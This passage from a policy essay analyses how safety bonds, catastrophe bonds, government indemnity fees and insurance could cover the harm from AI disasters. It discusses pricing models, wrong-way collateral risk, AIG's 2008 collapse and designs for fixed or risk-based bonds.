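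Another measure, expected shortfall, averages the losses in the worst 1% of years, so it changes smoothly with the estimated chance of disaster instead of jumping suddenly. In the example, half of those years contain the disaster, so the average is $50 billion. International rules for banks' trading losses use the worst 2.5% instead, which would give $20 billion. Both figures are only as reliable as the estimated chance of disaster.

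Real accidents would also vary in size. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of harm above $1 billion. If harms ten times as large are ten times as rare, a 99.9% standard requires a $10 billion bond. If they are only about three times as rare, it requires a $100 billion bond. There isn't enough history to tell which assumption is right.

The Basel Committee requires firms to test their margin models against what happened. That works for swaps, which produce a new price every day. But ten years without an AI disaster would barely help a regulator decide whether the yearly risk was 0.5% or 1%, because such a decade would have a 95% chance of occurring at the lower risk and a 90% chance at the higher one.

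Someone also has to decide which losses to count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lost lives and property account for $56 billion. Most of the rest was lost economic output, much of it caused by fear. A bond meant to compensate victims could be based on lost lives and property alone, because few people can sue over a weak economy, but a fee meant to make developers careful should reflect the total loss.

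### Asking experts

If there is no record of losses, a regulator could ask people who understand the systems to estimate the risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes how such estimates might set the fee for a government indemnity. An agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts would estimate in a yearly survey how likely each one was for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Developers would pay the fee each time they trained a model above a certain size.

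The survey would include the developers themselves, who know the most but have a reason to say the risk is low. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer, then earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 10% of their colleagues will put the chance above 1%, and 25% do, the experts who gave that answer earn more. In theory, experts who expect the others to answer honestly earn the most by answering honestly themselves.

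That may not be enough for a developer facing a $500 million fee. Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own answers, and making sure most respondents are independent. Developers could still agree to understate everyone's risk, so Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. A developer might also exaggerate its rivals' risk to raise their costs.

A more basic weakness is that honest experts can all be wrong in the same way. The method rewards surprisingly common answers rather than accurate ones, because nobody can check a 0.5% chance against one year's events. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. But a survey can give an answer now, and it lets developers reveal how worried they are without disclosing technical secrets.

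Trout criticises the old fees for US nuclear indemnities because they depended on a plant's maximum output and so gave its owner no reason to run it more safely. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw. To avoid it, the survey would have to assess each developer's safeguards separately, which is much more work than estimating the risk of a typical model of a given size.

A fee also differs from a bond because the money builds up slowly. An annual fee of $500 million matches the expected annual loss in the example, so a government collecting it would roughly break even over centuries. But a fund built from those fees would take 200 years to reach $100 billion, ignoring interest, and would hold only $1.5 billion if a disaster happened in the third year.

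### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers' prices would be a useful guide if insurers were willing to sell cover for an AI catastrophe. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the traditional tests of an insurable risk, including random losses, a limit to the worst case and a premium that both sides can accept. An AI catastrophe does badly on the worst-case test, and probably on the premium test.

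Insurers have been withdrawing coverage for even ordinary AI risks. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some of the exclusions took effect in January 2026.

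A few specialist insurers sell policies for AI failures such as false answers and leaked data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists limits of up to $50 million, at high prices and often with narrow coverage. Covering $100 billion would take 2,000 policies of that size. The policies are mainly for businesses that use AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, because three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses pay to use. A company harmed by such a fault would then have no insurance for it and more reason to sue the developer.

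Developers can buy some insurance. Insurance Journal reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. A year later, Sellers reported that Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives against lawsuits, was becoming more expensive.

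An insurer may refuse to cover a disaster because it thinks the risk is high, because it can't estimate the risk, or because one event could hit all its customers at once. A refusal therefore doesn't show how likely the disaster is, and it is little help to a regulator choosing between a $1 billion bond and a $10 billion one.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think insurers could eventually price AI risks from test results, because records of past losses go out of date quickly. Governments could help by sharing summary scores from classified tests, such as a score for how much a model assists a cyberattack. A regulator could use the same scores to decide which developers should post larger bonds, even if it couldn't turn them into a probability.

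### What investors would charge

The proposal for AI risk bonds includes a small economic model of the interest investors would demand. An investor with one dollar can buy a safe asset or an AI risk bond. The dollar grows to *r* in the safe asset. In the bond it grows to *R* if nothing triggers a payout, and the investor loses all of it if something does. The investor believes the chance of a payout is *p* and dislikes risk to a degree *a*. In a competitive market, the yield settles where the two choices are equally attractive:

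*(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)*

The expressions with *e* measure how much the investor values the money, and each extra dollar is worth less to the investor than the last. If safe assets yield 4% and the investor puts the chance of a payout at 2%, the model gives these results.

| Aversion to risk (*a*) | Yield the investor demands |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6.1% |
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 11.7% |
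| 3 | 23.4% |
| 4 | No yield is high enough |

The risk is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the investor's attitude. The model exaggerates this effect because it assumes the investor puts the whole dollar in one asset. A real fund could put 1% of its money in AI bonds and survive losing it, so it would probably accept a lower yield than those in the bottom rows.

In the model, investors charge less when they expect a system to do more good and when they are more certain about what it will do. Suppose investors expect the system's impact to be zero on some scale, and the bond pays out if it is −4 or lower. If the spread of likely outcomes (the model's parameter *s*) is 1, the chance of a payout is 1.8%, and an investor with *a* = 2 wants a yield of about 11%. If *s* is 2, the chance rises to 11.9% and the yield to about 150%. A developer could therefore save a lot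 of money by explaining its system better.

That is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but the model starts from investors' beliefs without explaining how they would form them. It also assumes a bell-shaped distribution of outcomes, in which disasters quickly become less likely as they get more extreme. The proposal uses this shape for convenience and argues that its conclusions don't depend on it. But the actual yields do depend on the shape, so a regulator can't use the model to estimate how much a bond would cost.

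Reti and Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, estimate a price for their AI catastrophe bonds. They assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year, and add four to six times that amount to get a coupon of 10% to 14%. At those rates, the $50 million a year they expect from five developers would pay for $357 million to $500 million of cover.

Reti and Weil set the multiple at four to six, a little above the range of about two to five that they report for past catastrophe bonds, because AI is new and hard to model. Investors usually define the multiple as the whole coupon divided by the expected loss. On that definition, the coupon would be 8% to 12%, and the same $50 million would support $417 million to $625 million of cover. But the estimate depends much more on the 2% expected loss, which Reti and Weil don't derive from any data. Their formula gives up to $2 billion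 of cover if the expected loss is 0.5%, but at most $200 million if it is 5%.

Reti and Weil hope trading in these bonds would reveal how large investors think the risk is. But a 10% coupon could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want to be paid five times that, or that they expect to lose 5% and want twice that. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues add that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so somebody would still have to assess the risk before anyone bought the bonds.

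The cyber market suggests that such bonds would start small. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. Evans (2026) reported in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* that no new cyber catastrophe bonds of the main type sold to large institutions had been issued that year by early September. Evans attributed this to wider conditions in the insurance market, so it doesn't prove that investors dislike cyber risk.

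### The cost of a $1 billion bond

A developer could post its own government bonds, pay a surety to guarantee the money, or pay investors to provide it. The table gives the rough yearly cost of each option for a $1 billion safety bond, assuming government bonds yield 4%.

| Source of the $1 billion | Yearly cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Spare cash | Close to zero | The developer would have held government bonds anyway |
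| Borrowed money | $50m | It borrows at 9% |
| New shares | Up to $80m | Shareholders expect a 12% return |
| Surety bond without collateral | $10m–$30m | The surety charges a strong company's usual 1% to 3% |
| Catastrophe bond | $100m–$140m | Investors charge Reti and Weil's coupon |

The figure for new shares is probably too high, because a company that holds more government bonds is a safer investment and its shareholders should accept a lower return. Using spare cash costs little only if the company doesn't need it for something else. Anthropic could set aside $1 billion of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz reported without much trouble, but a start-up spending everything it raises would have to find the money elsewhere.

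Surety bonds are cheap because sureties expect the customer to pay them back, so their usual price is a poor guide to what an AI developer would pay. A surety that guarantees a builder's work mostly worries that the builder will go bankrupt. A surety for an AI developer would also worry about a disaster that bankrupted the developer and left it unable to repay. The surety would then be taking nearly the same risk as a catastrophe bond investor and would want a similar price, or full collateral. If it took $1 billion of the developer's government bonds as collateral, the developer would pay the surety's fee on top of what it would cost to post the bonds directly.

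A catastrophe bond is one of the expensive options, but it adds $1 billion to what victims can collect, whereas part of the developer's own cash would have gone to them even if it had not been posted as collateral. Covering the whole $100 billion harm at a coupon of 10% to 14% would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year, many times the expected loss. Full cover is unaffordable, so the regulator has to choose how much of the damage to leave uncovered.

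### Would the bond make a developer more careful?

In the first example, a developer's owners had $20 billion to lose, and a $300 million precaution would halve a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The precaution was worth $500 million to society but only $100 million to the developer, so the developer had no financial reason to buy it. A bond that improves incentives should change that decision.

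Suppose the developer moves $5 billion of its existing cash into a trust for victims. Its owners still have $20 billion to lose, because the $5 billion was already at risk in a disaster and still is. The precaution is still worth $100 million to them, so they still won't buy it. The bond improves the victims' position against other creditors but does not improve safety.

In Shavell's 2005 model, a minimum asset rule works by bringing more assets into the business or by keeping out companies that don't have enough. If the developer sells $5 billion of new shares to fund the bond, its owners have $25 billion at stake and the precaution is worth $125 million to them. If the owners would otherwise have taken the $5 billion out as dividends, the bond keeps their stake at $20 billion rather than $15 billion, which also makes the precaution worth $25 million more. To make the developer buy the precaution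 in this way, the regulator would need to bring in another $40 billion.

A price that responds to risk can give the developer a much stronger incentive to reduce that risk. Under Reti and Weil's formula, the coupon is five to seven times the expected loss, so cutting the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point lowers the coupon by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. On a $5 billion catastrophe bond, that would save the developer $125 million to $175 million a year.

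| Arrangement | Value of the $300m precaution to the developer |
|---|---|
| No bond | $100m |
| $5bn bond from existing cash | $100m |
| $5bn bond from new shares | $125m |
| $5bn catastrophe bond, priced accurately | $225m–$275m |
| Government indemnity, with a fee equal to the expected harm | $500m |

A catastrophe bond of about $6 billion to $8 billion would be enough to make the developer buy the precaution, if investors noticed the improvement and cut the coupon to match. It is doubtful that they would, given how poorly cyber insurers distinguished safe customers from unsafe ones. The bond would also be far larger than the $500 million that Reti and Weil expect at first. On one developer's $100 million share of that $500 million, cutting the coupon from 14% to 10% would save only $4 million a year.

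Outside money can also make a developer less careful. If an accident causes $10 billion of damage and a catastrophe bond pays the first $5 billion, the developer loses only half as much as it would without the bond. Trout points out that larger insurance policies create more of this moral hazard, and lists deductibles among the ways insurers can limit it. The developer should therefore pay first, with investors covering damage beyond what it can afford. Trout would also bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks.

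A bond funded from existing cash could still deter some accidents by making the developer more likely to pay. Suppose victims of a $5 billion accident have a 40% chance of winning in court, but clearer payment rules give them an 80% chance of collecting from the bond. A precaution that halves a 1% risk of that accident is then worth $20 million to the developer instead of $10 million. This increase comes from the payment rules, so a larger bond that paid slowly or covered few accidents wouldn't produce it.

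### Collateral that falls in value with the developer

A developer short of cash might offer its own shares or chips instead of government bonds. A disaster that led to claims against the bond would also lower the share price, so the shares would lose value just when they were needed. The Basel Committee bars firms from posting their own securities because of this problem, known as wrong-way risk.

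Suppose a regulator lets a developer cover a $5 billion bond with its own shares, at the 15% haircut that Basel allows for major listed companies. The developer posts shares worth about $5.9 billion. If a disaster then cuts the share price by 80%, victims are left with $1.2 billion. The regulator could raise the haircut to 80% and demand $25 billion of shares, but if the developer goes bankrupt even those might be worth nothing.

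Chips lose value even without an accident. If they depreciate by 25% a year, $5 billion of chips are worth $2.8 billion after two years. A disaster might lead governments to halt the training of large models, which would put many chips on the market at once and could halve their price, to $1.4 billion. Chips would be somewhat better collateral if the accident was minor and other developers still wanted to rent them. Model weights would be worse collateral than chips in either case, because thieves would want them and the government might forbid the custodian to sell them.

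Shares in other companies may be no safer. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues cite an estimate that companies linked to AI produced about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. An index fund is therefore partly a bet on AI. A regulator copying Basel's list would accept one at a 15% haircut, which would probably be too small to cover the fall in its value after a serious AI disaster.

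The same problem can affect a guarantor. A bank that had lent heavily to data centres might be in trouble just when victims needed it to honour a letter of credit. The regulator could cap each bank's share of the guarantees and refuse guarantees from banks with large loans to the industry. Short-dated US government bonds have their own risks, but they are much less likely to lose value because of an AI accident.

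### AIG and the danger of late top-ups

It is risky for a regulator to keep the first bond small and ask for more when a developer starts to look dangerous, as the collapse of AIG in 2008 shows. The insurer had sold credit default swaps that protected banks against losses on mortgage securities. It generally posted no initial margin because it had a top credit rating when it sold many of the swaps. But it had to provide collateral later if the securities fell in price or rating agencies downgraded it.

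By the end of July 2008, AIG had posted roughly $16 billion in collateral on its credit default swaps, and it was also losing cash in its securities-lending business. On 15 September, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, which allowed its trading partners to demand well over $10 billion more in collateral. AIG couldn't raise the money in a market where other firms knew it was desperate, and the government rescued it the next day.

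The collateral protected the banks that received it, but each payment left AIG weaker, and the largest demands came when it was least able to meet them. If AIG had been required to post initial margin from the start, the swaps would have looked less profitable and it would probably have sold fewer.

An AI developer could get into the same trouble without causing any harm. Suppose it has posted a $2 billion bond, has $8 billion in cash left, and spends $500 million a month more than it earns. Its cash will last 16 months. Then a rival's model causes a frightening accident. The regulator raises every developer's bond to $8 billion, and investors postpone the developer's next funding round. After paying the extra $6 billion, the developer has only enough cash for four months. It might respond by cutting its security staff or rushing out a new model to earn money, which would make an accident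 more likely.

The Basel Committee discourages sudden large demands for initial margin triggered by a single threshold. It wants margin to build up gradually, and to be high enough in calm periods that firms don't have to post much more in a crisis. A safety regulator could likewise announce increases a year ahead and collect them in instalments. After a serious warning sign, it could restrict the dangerous model immediately and leave the bond unchanged. This would be safer for the public than taking cash the developer needed for repairs, and would avoid the preference problem that threatens top-ups after an accident.

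### Fixed, risk-based or paid in early?

A fixed bond amount is the easiest to administer and leaves the least to dispute, but it is harshest on small companies. A developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend up to $80 million a year, or 16% of its revenue, on a $1 billion bond funded with new shares. The same bond would cost Anthropic about 0.1% of its revenue, based on the third quarter of 2026. The expense could lead a start-up to close or sell itself to a larger rival, even if its models were no more dangerous than the rival's.

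Basing the amount on revenue would solve that problem, but a small company that trained a dangerous model would then post a small bond. Basing it on risk would be fairer, but no one can measure the risk. Regulators can still rank some dangers, and should require a larger bond for a model that can break into power companies' computers or a developer with poor security. But developers would study any scoring system to do well on it, and a company would probably sue if an official doubled its bond over a disputed test result.

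Basel's rules offer a useful compromise by letting firms calculate collateral with either a model or a fixed schedule. The schedule helps smaller firms that can't afford to build a model, and firms can't switch back and forth to get a lower figure. An AI regulator could publish a schedule of deliberately high bond amounts based on computing power and dangerous capabilities, then reduce the bond for developers that let independent testers examine their systems. The regulator could pay for small developers' tests so that the discount doesn't become another advantage for big companies.

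The timing of payments could also reduce the burden. Suppose every developer had to put 2% of each funding round into its bond. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion, so its bond would now hold $2.8 billion, while a start-up that had raised $2 billion would have posted $40 million. Developers would pay when investors were optimistic, and some of the money would be new capital, which a bond needs to improve incentives. But the size of a funding round reflects what investors hope to earn, not how much damage the company could do. Google's AI business doesn't need funding rounds, so a company like Google would need a separate rule.

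A fixed amount makes more sense for containment, because the cost is fairly predictable and a small developer with fewer models would need less. For compensation, the regulator could combine a steadily growing deposit with a yearly fee based on risk. A mistaken fee is easier to correct than a mistaken deposit, because the regulator can adjust it using the next year's survey or test results, without forcing anyone to find billions of dollars at once.

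Small developers could also buy shared cover for losses above their own deposits. If ten developers each needed $500 million of cover and were unlikely to have accidents in the same year, a $1 billion pool would usually be enough, and each would contribute $100 million instead of $500 million. The saving would disappear if they all built products on the same underlying model, because one flaw could lead all ten to claim at once.

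Some developers might move abroad to avoid posting a bond. The Basel Committee set margin standards internationally partly because it feared that trading would shift to places with lower requirements. A country could limit this by requiring a bond from anyone who sells access to a frontier model there, wherever it was trained. That would treat foreign and domestic sellers alike, but it wouldn't reach a foreign developer that published its weights for free and had no assets in the country.
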